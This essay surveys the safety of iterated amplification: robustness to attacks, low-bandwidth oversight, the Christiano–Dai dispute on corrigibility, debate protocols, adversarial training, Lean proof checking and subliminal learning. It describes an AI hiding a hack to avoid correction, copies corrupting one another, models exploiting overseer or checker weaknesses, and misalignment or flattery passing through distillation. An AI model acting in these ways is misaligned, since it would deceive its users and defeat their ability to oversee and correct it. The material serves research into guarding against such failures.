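Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, reproduced the benefit on open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. They also showed that more computation consistently makes a model less robust if the attacker can see its intermediate steps, probably because each extra step is another chance for something harmful to appear. An amplified system writes far more intermediate text than one model, and its copies act on that text, so a builder should test the messages between copies as well as the final answer. Wu and Xiang add that hidden reasoning can still be vulnerable when a model uses tools while it reasons, or when an attacker extracts the reasoning.

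*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and proposed that the benefit is larger when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. Christiano's scheme similarly needs a starting agent that can already answer the simplest questions safely. A builder whose individual copies of a model fail often should probably make the model more robust before using computation on amplification.

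An assessor can adapt the human trial to an amplified system. Two groups of similarly skilled attackers get the same fixed budget, one to attack a single copy and the other to attack the whole system, without knowing which they face. The assessor counts the attempts per success on each target, then replays every successful attack on the other target. With twenty successes per target, as in OpenAI's trial, the assessor would detect a fivefold difference in attempts per success but could easily miss a 50% rise. The assessor should also record how much computation the attackers and the system each used, because using more computation per call doesn't by itself make a system more secure.

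## Judging what is lost when inputs are small

A limit on input size protects the copies, but it also removes any skill that works only on larger inputs. Wei Dai's example was translation. Someone who has learned French from thousands of examples can translate a sentence on sight without being able to explain how. They can use that knowledge only by reading a sentence and seeing what translation comes to mind, so the group can't use it if no copy may read a whole sentence.

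Suppose the engineer's file contains a letter saying "L'inspecteur nous a posé un lapin". This literally means that the inspector put down a rabbit for us, but a French speaker knows it means he never turned up. Copies that each read one word will report a rabbit. A more careful group could find the right meaning by searching a dictionary of idioms for an entry containing both [posé] and [lapin]. But a dictionary won't help them detect the writer's anger if it comes across only in the letter as a whole.

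Some skills that look indivisible can be split into smaller steps. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argued about what a picture showed. A debater might say that it showed a cat because it had pointed ears, then defend that by describing the lines at the edge of an ear, and continue down to a single pixel, which was all the judge could look at. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily. One reply, in the discussion of William Saunders's essay *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), was that this works only if the judge can say what separates the two categories. People can reliably tell apart photographs of two similar-looking people without knowing which features they are using.

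In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano proposed splitting such tasks anyway and accepting the loss. Translations would get worse, and after enough rounds the system might know no French and only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. He called what remains an impoverished overseer, one that can answer only the billion most common questions. The system would have to get its French from dictionaries or human translators and keep what it learned in notes. Christiano accepted that these outside sources bring back some of the risk, but hoped to separate that risk from the problem of training the agent.

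### Whether an impoverished overseer is enough

Christiano's main question about this overseer is whether it is still universal, meaning that large enough groups of copies could become arbitrarily smart instead of getting stuck at some level. An overseer can lack some piece of knowledge and still be universal.

Because the overseer's inputs come from a fixed set, a builder could replace it with a lookup table that lists its answer to every allowed question. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts a task could be done with many calls to such a table should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it. The table would be large but not absurdly so, since 4,000 people taking 30 seconds per answer could write a billion answers in about a year. It would also be brittle, because it would need a separate entry for every misspelling that a person would understand anyway.

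Universality is easy to get in one sense, because any computer can be built from a single suitable type of logic gate, the smallest working part of a computer circuit, and a table of four entries can describe that gate. One critic of the approach noted that each copy could imitate a gate, but that safe parts don't in general make a safe whole. Yudkowsky similarly argued that if the individual copies contribute little, the group's intelligence must come from how they interact, and that an interaction that makes a very capable system out of weak copies might also make an incorrigible system out of corrigible ones.

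Christiano therefore needs a set of simple questions and answers, which he calls a core for reasoning, that makes groups more capable without making them incorrigible. If people are universal, some core exists, because the set of every question a person can put into words in a lifetime would be one. Finding a small core probably requires a better understanding of intelligence. Christiano thought that if amplification works well, it is about equally likely to use an explicit core that researchers understand or a messy one learned from people. An explicit core would be much easier to analyse.

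In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano later tried to define a more demanding kind of universality. A system is "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. The amplified group needs to be well informed because it supervises the training of the next model. Suppose that model learns to translate whole letters and mistranslates a safety warning. A group that can no longer understand French may not notice the error, or that it was deliberate if it was. The limit on input size that protects the group from bad inputs can therefore leave it less able to judge the model it is training.

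### Dai's argument about corrigibility

Dai argued that corrigibility might be lost in the same way as the ability to translate. Someone who wants to be helpful has to work out what a request means, form a picture of the person who made it, and weigh the literal request against that person's values and need to stay in control. People do much of this without being able to explain how. If that knowledge works only on whole requests with their context, copies that see only small pieces can't use it.

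Ambiguity makes the problem harder to notice, because it takes a good grasp of language to see that a sentence has more than one meaning. If the engineer writes "clean up the failed inspections", this might mean repeating the inspections, correcting the paperwork or deleting the records. A copy with a poor grasp of the language may think of only one meaning and see no reason to ask. Dai expected the safe version of the system to be too literal and misread requests without realising it.

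He also doubted that the system could make up for this by learning from outside sources. If its literal-minded copies have to learn from outside what helpfulness involves, it isn't clear what the system adds over training a model on those sources directly. Consulting people also brings back the original dilemma, because large pieces of the input may corrupt them, and if they see only small pieces, they lose the same knowledge that the copies lost.

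Christiano replied that misreading a request is a failure of competence, not of corrigibility. Dai gave the example of an AI asked to make some money, which hacks into a bank without leaving a trace because it doesn't know its user would object. Christiano didn't count this as incorrigible, but he would if the AI hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it, or if it weakened the usual ways for users to find out and give feedback. He thought a system could more plausibly avoid these failures than misreadings, because they require it to do something, whereas it can misread a request just by failing to notice something.

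He did agree that a small core couldn't reliably detect ambiguity. He hoped the core would never optimise in an incorrigible way, and would get better at modelling the user and noticing ambiguity as the group grew. The system would then need only enough competence that its remaining mistakes didn't stop users from correcting it. He thought a competent agent would easily avoid the bank mistake, and that the mistake wouldn't be serious enough to stop users from correcting the system.

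Part of the disagreement was about what "corrigibility" meant. Christiano's 2017 description included helping users make better decisions and keep control of their resources, and Dai took this to require a nearly human ability to understand users. Christiano said he had meant that the system should help as well as it could. Dai acknowledged the misunderstanding and added a note to his essay saying that he and Christiano used the term differently. Christiano called the essay a reasonable response to what he had published, and a reasonable but not decisive objection to his plan.

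### Where the reply holds up

Christiano's distinction is useful because a system that misreads a request will generally stop when the user points out the mistake. But the user has to notice the mistake first. If the engineer's system deletes the failed inspections, it may also delete the record that would have shown the engineer what went wrong. An honest mistake can therefore reduce human control as much as a deliberate act.

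The size of the problem depends on how often the system asks about ambiguous requests. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests are ambiguous, and the system guesses wrong half the time when it doesn't ask. A system that notices and asks about 90% of the ambiguous requests will misread two or three, while one that notices 30% will misread 17 or 18. If each misreading has a 10% chance of causing irreversible harm, the first system causes such harm about once in 4,000 requests and the second about once in 570.

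A builder can make correction depend less on the copies' understanding. An ordinary program can keep a log that no copy can alter and require confirmation before any copy deletes a record, spends money or sends a message. The program would catch the deletion no matter how badly the copies had misread the request.

Some consequential actions would be missed because they look routine. A forum writer, zhukeepa, argued that a corrigible system must know which actions its user would consider high-impact, so that it can check them, and that this requires seeing the world much as the user does. Christiano disagreed that corrigibility requires this. He would not call a system incorrigible if it destroyed something valuable because it didn't recognise the decision as important. Even under that definition, a builder still has to prevent such losses.

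Dai also worried about timing. A system that has to learn about people from scratch while it is running may need superhuman speed or intelligence to do so. Until then, Dai thought, it would be either dangerous or not generally useful. Christiano disagreed that it would be unacceptably dangerous. Today's language models start with much of this understanding, which helps, but a copy that is allowed to read only two words can't do much with it. Splitting tasks into small pieces may also harm judgements about what people want more than it harms skills with checkable results. If so, the system's power would grow faster than its ability to know when to ask.

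Christiano listed some developments that could resolve much of the dispute before anyone builds very powerful AI. They include a clearer concept of corrigibility, progress towards a core that people could test, and experiments showing how complex tasks divide into simpler ones.

### High- and low-bandwidth oversight

Saunders compared the two kinds of overseer:

| | High-bandwidth overseer | Low-bandwidth overseer |
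|---|---|---|
| What it can read | Whatever fits in its working time, from 15 minutes to a day | Inputs from a fixed set, including the replies of other copies |
| Main advantage | Keeps human common sense, and a builder could try some version now | A tester can check the allowed inputs for attacks |
| Main weakness | One corrupted copy can corrupt others | Loses knowledge that people can't explain |
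| What researchers must solve first | How to divide hard tasks into pieces of that length | How to divide tasks into tiny pieces while staying corrigible, and how to handle hard philosophical questions explicitly |

Saunders argued that with a low-bandwidth overseer, people work out how to reason explicitly and the AI learns from that, rather than really learning to reason from people. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, he warned against believing in the scheme because the high-bandwidth version seems workable, then counting Christiano's optimism, which was mostly about the low-bandwidth version, as further support. Saunders became more nervous about whether the approach would work after he separated the two versions.

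Christiano saw reasons to work on high-bandwidth oversight anyway. If it fails, the low-bandwidth version will fail too, and if it succeeds, researchers may be able to divide its pieces further. It might also serve for limited tasks over a limited time while researchers develop something safer. He thought training the final model against worst-case failures might secure the high-bandwidth version, even if the overseer remained open to attack.

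A commenter suggested using the high-bandwidth system only once, to construct the core for a low-bandwidth one, which would expose the less secure high-bandwidth system to fewer inputs. Another participant objected that a corrupted system might hide an attack in the core that could corrupt the people who check it. The reply was that a group of 10¹⁵ copies might be large enough for the job and still safe enough, even if a group of 10²⁰ was not safe. For example, if each call independently has a one in 10¹⁸ chance of being corrupted, the smaller group has about a 0.1% chance of containing a corrupted call, while the larger one would contain about 100 on average.

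Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, thought a low-bandwidth overseer probably couldn't compete with AI systems built in other ways, and preferred to filter out strange inputs. Dai asked whether Christiano agreed, recalling that Christiano had been evenly split between the two versions. The versions differ in degree, so a builder can set the limit on input size anywhere between the extremes and compare the results.

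### Evidence from people and models working on pieces

Ought's trial with film reviews gives an idea of the loss, since even the best settings rejected more than half of the true claims. The judges could read whole sentences, so a ten-word limit would probably make the loss larger.

By then, Ought had moved from having people produce answers in pieces to having them evaluate answers in pieces. This keeps some skills that splitting would remove, because one model can translate the whole letter and the copies only have to check its work. But that model reads the whole input, so the limit on input size no longer protects it. Training it to produce answers that pass the checks also rewards it for exploiting weaknesses in them. Dai feared there could be too many kinds of weakness to guard against. If 4% of arguments for false claims get through, as in Ought's trial, a model that tries 50 of them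 independently has an 87% chance of getting at least one through.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubted that splitting problems would work at all, partly because human organisations do it poorly. He thought they struggle most with credit assignment, working out whose contribution caused a success or failure. Dai objected that people in organisations have an incentive to distort the credit they receive, while copies with a single shared goal wouldn't. Economists mostly explain inefficiency in organisations by the conflicting goals of their members. Dai asked why the problems would remain with shared goals and almost unlimited free labour.

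Wentworth answered that he had still seen them in start-ups of about 20 people where he had worked, although nearly everyone there seemed to want the same thing. He also expected copies of people to keep some bad habits, such as leaving out evidence against their own answers. Answers without that evidence look stronger, so they would tend to get passed further up the tree.

Another participant described a shared house during the early pandemic. The housemates trusted one another to be honest but spent hours each week negotiating which activities were safe. They then agreed that anyone could do anything if they estimated the infection risk and paid the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. This ended most of the negotiation.

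The story supports Wentworth, because information was hard to share even among people with the same goals. It is also mildly encouraging about small inputs, because a price is a very short message and it replaced hours of talk once someone found the right thing to measure. An amplified system could benefit from similar formats, but someone has to design them for each kind of task. Even with a good format, a housemate who misjudges the risk will pay the wrong price.

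Tests of language models provide less evidence about small inputs. In the teams that Kim, Gu and colleagues studied, the value of splitting depended on the task. When Xiang and colleagues had a model write biographies from keywords, quality dropped if the final writer saw only fragments. But in all these systems some copy could read whole passages, so the results don't show how much would be lost under a ten-word limit.

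### Deciding whether a task survives a limit

Whether a task survives depends more on where its answer comes from than on how hard it is. The engineer's file contains easy and difficult cases:

| Task | Likely result with very small inputs |
|---|---|
| Find the valve's pressure rating | Survives, because the rating is in one place |
| Add up the costs on a hundred pages | Survives, because a program can combine the figures |
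| Decide whether a letter is angry | Mostly lost, unless single phrases show it |
| Tell two similar signatures apart | Lost, unless an expert can name the differences |
| Work out what "clean up the failed inspections" means | Partly lost, but the system can recover by asking |

An assessor can check a task before the builder commits to a limit:

1. Give experts some finished examples and ask them to write down how they reached each answer. Ask other people to apply those instructions without seeing the experts' answers. If they do much worse than the experts, the task probably depends on knowledge that splitting will remove.
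2. Run the task on harmless inputs with one copy that reads everything, with a group whose copies can read full pages, and with a group under the proposed limit. The gap between the first two scores is the cost of splitting the work, and the gap between the last two is the cost of the limit.
3. Give the limited group ten times the budget. If its score rises, the builder can buy back some of the loss with computation. If the score stays flat, the skill is probably missing.
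4. Write 100 ambiguous requests and 100 clear ones, and count how often each system asks what the user meant. The clear requests matter because a system that always asks would otherwise look perfect. If the unrestricted copy asks about 85 of the ambiguous requests and the limited group asks about 60, the limit has removed part of what keeps the user in control.
5. Sort the limited group's mistakes by whether the user would notice them and could undo them. A higher error rate may be acceptable for a draft that an engineer will read, but not for deleting records.
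6. For any skill that is missing, look for an outside tool or person who can supply it without having power to act. The system can pass a translated letter to the engineer unread, but if a copy has to act on the translation, its contents must fit within the limit too.

If the limited group fails the fourth test, more computation on the task itself may not help, because the group doesn't detect that it needs to ask. The extra copy that reads a whole page and can only raise a warning could also help here by flagging unclear requests. An attack could suppress its warnings, so the confirmation rule has to stay in place.

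## What a worst-case guarantee would have to cover

Votes, checks and input limits lower the chance that an amplified system goes wrong. A worst-case guarantee is a stronger promise, because it holds for every allowed input and every allowed pattern of faults. No single test can support a promise that a system will never turn against its user, but an assessor can break the promise into five claims and look for evidence for each:

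1. No copy fails malignly on any allowed input, apart from rare chance failures.
2. Only a limited number of steps can be bad at once, even if an attacker picks which.
3. The rule for splitting tasks never asks a copy for incorrigible work.
4. The method for combining answers gives a safe result whenever the first three claims hold.
5. The distilled model has the same properties as the group it replaces.

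The claims cover only malign failures. A system could satisfy all five and still overlook the drainage problem on page 47.

Some schemes already support individual claims in narrow cases. Testing every input supports the first claim for a small set of inputs, and estimates of rare failures give weaker support for larger sets. Certified isolation supports the second claim if an attacker can corrupt only a known number of passages. Consensus sampling supports the fourth for short answers if enough of the models are safe. The third claim has the least support because nobody has a general rule for recognising a bad split, such as the one that treats an estimate of the user's values as final.

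### Faults that an adversary chooses

In von Neumann's model, parts fail at random. An attacker who can choose which parts fail and what they output needs only one bad part, the one that produces the final output. Researchers who study chosen faults therefore limit what a bad part can do. In the short-circuit model, a bad gate outputs one of its inputs instead of the correct result. The attacker sees the whole design and the data, then picks the bad gates and which input each one outputs. But a bad gate can't output a value that isn't among its inputs, so if they are all 0, it still outputs 0.

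Kalai, Lewko and Rao, in *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors*, showed how to rebuild any formula so that it survives many such faults. A formula is a tree-shaped circuit, in which each gate sends its output to only one other gate. Their simplest case is "x AND y", which is 1 only if x and y are both 1. They replace the single gate with a tree of AND gates. A position at the bottom of the tree gets x if the path to it from the top has mostly left turns, and y otherwise.

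Suppose x is 0 and y is 1, so the right answer is 0. We can follow a path down from the top gate, turning left at every good gate and taking the input that each bad gate passes on. If fewer than half the gates on the path are bad, most of the turns are left turns, so the path ends at x, which is 0. This 0 carries back up the path, because a good AND gate outputs 0 when any of its inputs is 0, and each bad gate passes on the 0 it receives. The top gate therefore correctly outputs 0.

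Most formulas mix AND gates with OR gates, which makes them harder to protect. Karchmer and Wigderson showed that a formula with d layers corresponds to a conversation of d messages between two people. One person has an input that makes the formula 0, the other has an input that makes it 1, and they must find a place where their inputs differ. Kalai, Lewko and Rao designed conversations that survive corrupted messages and translated them back into formulas. The resulting formulas compute the correct output as long as fewer than about a tenth of the gates on every path from an input to the output are bad. If gates can have three inputs, the limit rises to about a sixth.

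Braverman, Efremenko and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Short-Circuit Resilient Formulas*, raised the limit to just under a fifth. They also proved that no method can reach a fifth for every formula unless the rebuilt formulas grow exponentially. Borrowing an idea from blockchains, they have each message in a conversation point back to the sender's last message that arrived intact, so one intact message lets the receiver recover all the earlier intact ones.

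This protection makes formulas much larger. To survive e bad AND gates and e bad OR gates on every path, the two-input method turns a formula d layers deep into one with 4d + 10e layers. A full tree of ten layers has about 1,000 gates. If e is also ten, the rebuilt formula has 140 layers and tolerates about 7% bad gates of each type per path, but a full tree of that depth has about 10^42 gates. *Circuits Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* (Efremenko, Haeupler and colleagues, 2022) gives much smaller designs, whose size grows only slightly faster than the original formula's, but they tolerate only one bad gate in 51 on each path. The paper also covers circuits that use the same result in several places, with a larger increase in size.

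### What carries over to trees of agents

A builder can borrow the idea of counting bad steps along each path to the final answer instead of across the whole system. A rebuilt formula can still compute the right answer with a very large number of bad gates, as long as no single path has too many. In the same way, a hundred bad copies scattered across a system may do less harm than three in a row on the path from page 47 to the engineer.

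The limit on what a bad gate can do also applies to some steps. A copy that chooses between proposals can be limited to replying with a number, and an ordinary program can then pass on the chosen proposal unchanged. If all the proposals are good, a corrupted copy choosing between them can't do harm. This doesn't work for a copy that has to write something new, such as a single list of risks combined from ten partial lists. A builder should therefore leave the last step to a program, a vote or a person rather than to a single copy that writes freely.

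The fractions don't carry over to amplified systems. They apply to formulas rebuilt to be very deep, while an amplified system might have three layers. One bad step in three is already more than a fifth, so a limit below a fifth would allow no bad steps. Nobody knows how to rebuild a task such as "summarise the risks" the way these methods rebuild an AND gate, because the proofs rely on each gate having an exactly defined output.

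The theorems have an advantage over the usual voting calculations because they don't require faults to be independent. However, a sentence that corrupts every copy it reaches could make a whole path bad, and then no theorem applies. Evidence for the second claim therefore has to come from tests of how often copies fail together and from limits on how far any piece of text can travel.

### Flaws that nobody can find

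Even if every copy is honest, a long argument can contain a flaw that no copy can locate. This is a serious problem for debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges only a small part of the argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025).

Suppose one debater, Alice, says that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test shows the other debater, Bob, that she is wrong, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take far too long. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of these claims must be false, but neither debater knows which. If Bob has to pick the false one, he will usually pick a true one, and Alice can split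 that range into ten as well. With three rounds of splitting, Bob's guesses lead to the flaw in only one debate in 1,000.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob can respond to Alice's argument without finding the flaw in it. He gives a probability for each of her claims, and she has to say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, she gains 0.1, and if it is false, she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. She also gets little reward for her original answer, because that reward depends on Bob's first estimate, and he knows that the number isn't prime. The debate then moves to the claim that Alice picked, and the person judges only the last and smallest claim.

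Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always use a limited amount of extra computation to find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth on average. But their bound on that computation grows more than eightfold with each extra claim per split. One factor in it is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the method suits trees that split each question into very few parts.

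An honest Alice needs her argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its result is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, no matter how the errors are correlated.

Suppose 20 of 30 studies find that a drug works, and we conclude that it works because most studies support it. If five of the 20, chosen at random, are wrong, the majority disappears. Each of the 20 is wrong with probability 1/4, but the conclusion fails every time, so ρ is 4. Now suppose a structure is safe only if all 1,000 of its welds hold. If exactly one weld is bad and nobody knows which, each claim that a weld holds is wrong with probability 1/1,000, but the conclusion that the structure is safe is certainly wrong, so ρ is 1,000.

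Stability determines how strongly the debate rewards honesty. The honest Alice's average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 for the drug argument but only 1/10^12 for arguments as delicate as the one about the welds, and a payoff that small would be too weak a signal for training to pick up.

Unstable arguments make the method less useful but not less safe. If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true answer, Bob can defeat them and the system rejects the answer, but he can still defeat false arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future systems might use machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, which tend to be unstable, and debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

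The result supports the fourth claim only on average. The payoffs encourage the debaters to answer correctly, but the judge can still be wrong on any particular question. The proof also averages over a fixed distribution of questions, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the question. An early version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers found and corrected the error and joined the paper, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

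A builder can partly measure stability by altering sub-answers in records of real runs and seeing how often the final answer changes. Random changes alone can miss harmful combinations of errors. If each sub-answer is independently wrong 5% of the time, the majority for the drug almost never disappears, even though five well-chosen errors would remove it. A model should also search for the smallest set of changes that reverses the answer.

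### Three tools for the single copy

The first claim requires a copy that never fails malignly on any allowed input. Christiano thought difficulty with worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI systems built with current methods might prove impossible. In 2018 he described adversarial training, transparency and verification as tools that might help. He expected all three to work much better if the overseer is smarter than the model being trained, and amplification should provide such an overseer.

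In adversarial training, one system searches for inputs that make the model fail, and the builder trains the model on those inputs. The search always misses some. In Christiano's example, finding the Nth failure might take 2^N seconds, so a search a thousand times as long would find only about ten more failures. Meanwhile, the model keeps encountering new situations.

He suggested that the builder could help the searcher by amplifying it, or by letting it alter some of the model's internal computation as well as the input. The builder could also count a success whenever the searcher gets the model to think in a way that would lead to a catastrophe in other circumstances. But a searcher that can change anything inside the model can always cause a failure, so the builder has to allow only changes that could arise naturally.

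In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried a simple version of adversarial training at Redwood Research. They trained a filter to reject sentences that continued a story if a character got hurt in them. Contractors looked for injuries that the filter missed, first unaided and later with a tool that suggested replacement words, and the researchers retrained the filter on the results. The average time to find a new failure then rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

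Adversarial training roughly doubled the work of finding an attack, which is what Christiano wanted from each round of security amplification, but the experiment doesn't show that the doubling would continue. The filter also made no fewer mistakes on ordinary text, missing two of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training.

Four months later, Ziegler published a more critical account, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, under the name dmz (2022). A colleague had taken about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a character's eyes exploded and he died, and the filter gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the filter learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. The contractors had also mostly written borderline cases, because their instructions rewarded low filter scores rather than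 serious injuries.

The filter's mistakes were benign failures in Christiano's sense, since a filter that misunderstands a sentence will let an injury through even if it is trying its best. Ziegler recommended that later work use tasks in which only a capable model can cause a catastrophe. Such catastrophes should be easier to avoid, because the model only has to refrain from causing them. His team moved on to simpler tasks that a program could score. The general problem remained, and six months later *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, pointed out that even systems with superhuman skill at one task were highly vulnerable to attack.

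Transparency means looking inside the model to predict when it would fail. Christiano thought this would be easier for malign failures than for benign ones, because a malign failure uses the model's intelligence, and training develops intelligence only in the parts of the model that do something on the training data. The machinery behind a malign failure should therefore be active during training, even if it does no harm there. A researcher could look for it by studying the model on ordinary training data, without guessing the input that would trigger the failure.

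If builders use transparency to find failures and repeatedly train away the ones they understand, the failures that remain may be ones nobody can understand. Christiano thought a builder with any doubts about the methods should treat a single catastrophic flaw as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

### Carrying a trusted model from round to round

Verification aims to prove that no input makes the model behave badly. Such proofs are very hard for large models, and they also need a specification, an exact description of the behaviour to prove. Amplification might supply one. If the third and fourth claims hold, a builder who already trusts a model can also trust a slower system made of ten copies of it and a fixed rule for combining their answers. The builder trains a fast model to replace this system and verifies that the fast model never does anything the system would call catastrophic.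 The fast model then becomes the trusted model for the next round.

The first model has no trusted predecessor. Christiano suggested limiting it to a small range of questions, using a weaker model, or starting from a simple and explicit core of reasoning. Exhaustive testing can work at this stage. If the first copies read two words from a fixed list, an assessor can try all 10⁸ inputs. But the group is distilled to produce a model that can safely read a sentence, and there are far too many sentences to test. From the second round on, the first claim depends on verification or some other reason to trust distillation.

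One reader objected that this would take a great deal of computation. Verifying a model may take many times more queries than training it, and the gap may widen as the model's surroundings get more complex. Here every query to the specification also means running the whole group. Christiano replied that the group is only somewhat slower than the model. If each group has ten copies, each check takes about ten times as much computation as one answer. Verification might also add little computation if almost any model could avoid catastrophe with a small adjustment, while the task takes nearly all of the model's capacity. The reader agreed that the computation required is not always prohibitive.

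Christiano also considered verifying a model without a full specification. The builder uses a checker that can recognise a catastrophe and gives an imagined attacker more power than any real one, for example by letting it choose a simplified version of the model's internal states. If that attacker can't cause a catastrophe, no real input can, and ruling out the stronger attacker may be easier than checking every input. He found none of these ideas satisfactory on its own.

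### A proof that survives any number of bad steps

Computer-checked proofs already give mathematics a guarantee of this strength. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Without that check, it would be almost worthless as evidence. Even if each line had only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all 17 million were right would be about one in 24 million. Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, so it doesn't matter how many bad steps the AI wrote along the way.

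The guarantee still depends on a few things outside the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for certifying the result:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully checked the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library.
- Dozens of people compiled the proof and got the same output.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly that statement.
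- Several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

The people running the checkers used an exported copy that contained only the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

The assumptions behind a proof also matter, because a proof that assumes its own conclusion is useless. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) confirmed that the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also replayed all 175,187 modules through Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs.

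If the kernel accepts false proofs, everything else fails. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became good at finding bugs in the kernel and other checkers in 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen one do so unless someone asked it to. Running several checkers is a kind of reliability amplification, since a bug in one is probably not in the others. Breitner went further and wrote a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. His first attempt justified every step of every proof in a simpler logical system, which was too slow to be practical. Proving the checker correct once avoids that slowdown.

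For a theorem, a trusted way of combining steps makes most of the other claims unnecessary. The theorem can be relied on even if the AI is careless or hostile, as long as the statement is right, the checker is sound and the files can't tamper with the check. The certificate covers only the theorem, not anything else the AI did while working on the proof.

Corrigibility has no equivalent of the vetted statement. Christiano's account is informal, and an exact version would have to cover what the user knows, what they would want to know, and what would keep them in control. The same action can be corrigible in one case and not another. Deleting the failed inspections is fine if the engineer understands what will disappear and asks for it, but harmful if it hides a mistake. A checker that sees only the delete command can't distinguish these cases.

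A builder can still specify some parts exactly, such as the rules that protect the log and require the engineer's approval for deletions. An ordinary program enforces these rules, so they hold no matter how many copies go bad. But a system can obey all of them and still write the engineer a misleading reply about the overflow valve.

### Faults that training adds

A worst-case guarantee would also have to cover distillation, because a model distilled from a perfectly safe group can still be unsafe. Christiano noted that security amplification removes only the weaknesses that come from the human overseer. The learning process adds others, and a model can fail on inputs unlike any in its training.

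Training for high scores adds a danger, because the learner's search also turns up answers that exploit the overseer's weaknesses. Christiano suggested, among other measures, keeping the learner close to a model that only imitates the overseer, which limits how far the search can go. He thought such measures might help, but that the builder would still have to fix the overseer's weaknesses.

Models can also pass traits to other models through data that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student then often names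 cats as its favourite animal. In the 2025 work, misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in a similar way.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, a small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student towards the teacher. This is a problem for iterated amplification, in which each round starts from the last round's model. Suppose the copies have picked up a habit of hiding their mistakes. A builder might go back to the clean model they came from and train it on the group's answers, after removing every dishonest one. The clean model shares its starting weights with the copies, so even the honest answers might pass the habit on to it.

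It is unclear how much of this would happen in practice, because Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They used a student model's default instructions while training it on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student's answers then mentioned wolves 50% of the time under the same instructions, but only 13% of the time with no instructions. The effect also depended on the size of the LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that many builders train instead of the whole model. It disappeared when they trained all the weights.

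Four months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did produce the effect while training all the weights of a small model. They also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. When teacher and student began as the same model, 97% of students preferred the animal more strongly than any comparison student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different designs, 14% did, typically by 2.5 points. A builder can therefore reduce the risk, but probably not remove it, by training the new model from an unrelated starting point.

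Misalignment can pass from teacher to student even when the student writes all the training text, so filtering that text isn't enough. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested distillation in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher only gives the probability of each word. Misalignment passed to the student more strongly than when it trained on the teacher's answers. The researchers conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment as well as on the data. An aligned teacher also broadly restored alignment in misaligned students, so distillation from a group that really is aligned may remove some faults as well as add them.

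Most defences require the builder to know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't. One teacher writes datasets for several tasks, and a separate student is trained on each from the same starting weights. Learning a skill should change the students' weights differently from task to task, while a hidden trait should change them in about the same way every time, so the method compares the changes and looks for the most consistent one. A researcher can exaggerate that change to see how the student's behaviour shifts, then remove it if it is harmful. In tests on a seven-billion-parameter model, this recovered the hidden animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no loss of skill.

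An amplified system suits this test because it already produces answers on many kinds of task. However, the method always finds some consistent change, harmful or not, and it can fail if a harmful trait helps with the tasks. Egan and colleagues think this is unlikely for traits such as flattery. The risk is greater in an amplified system, because a habit of telling the overseer what it wants to hear could raise scores on almost every task, and the method might then mistake that habit for skill. An assessor can look for the habit more directly by giving the new model questions whose honest answers the overseer would score badly, and comparing its replies with those of the group that trained it.
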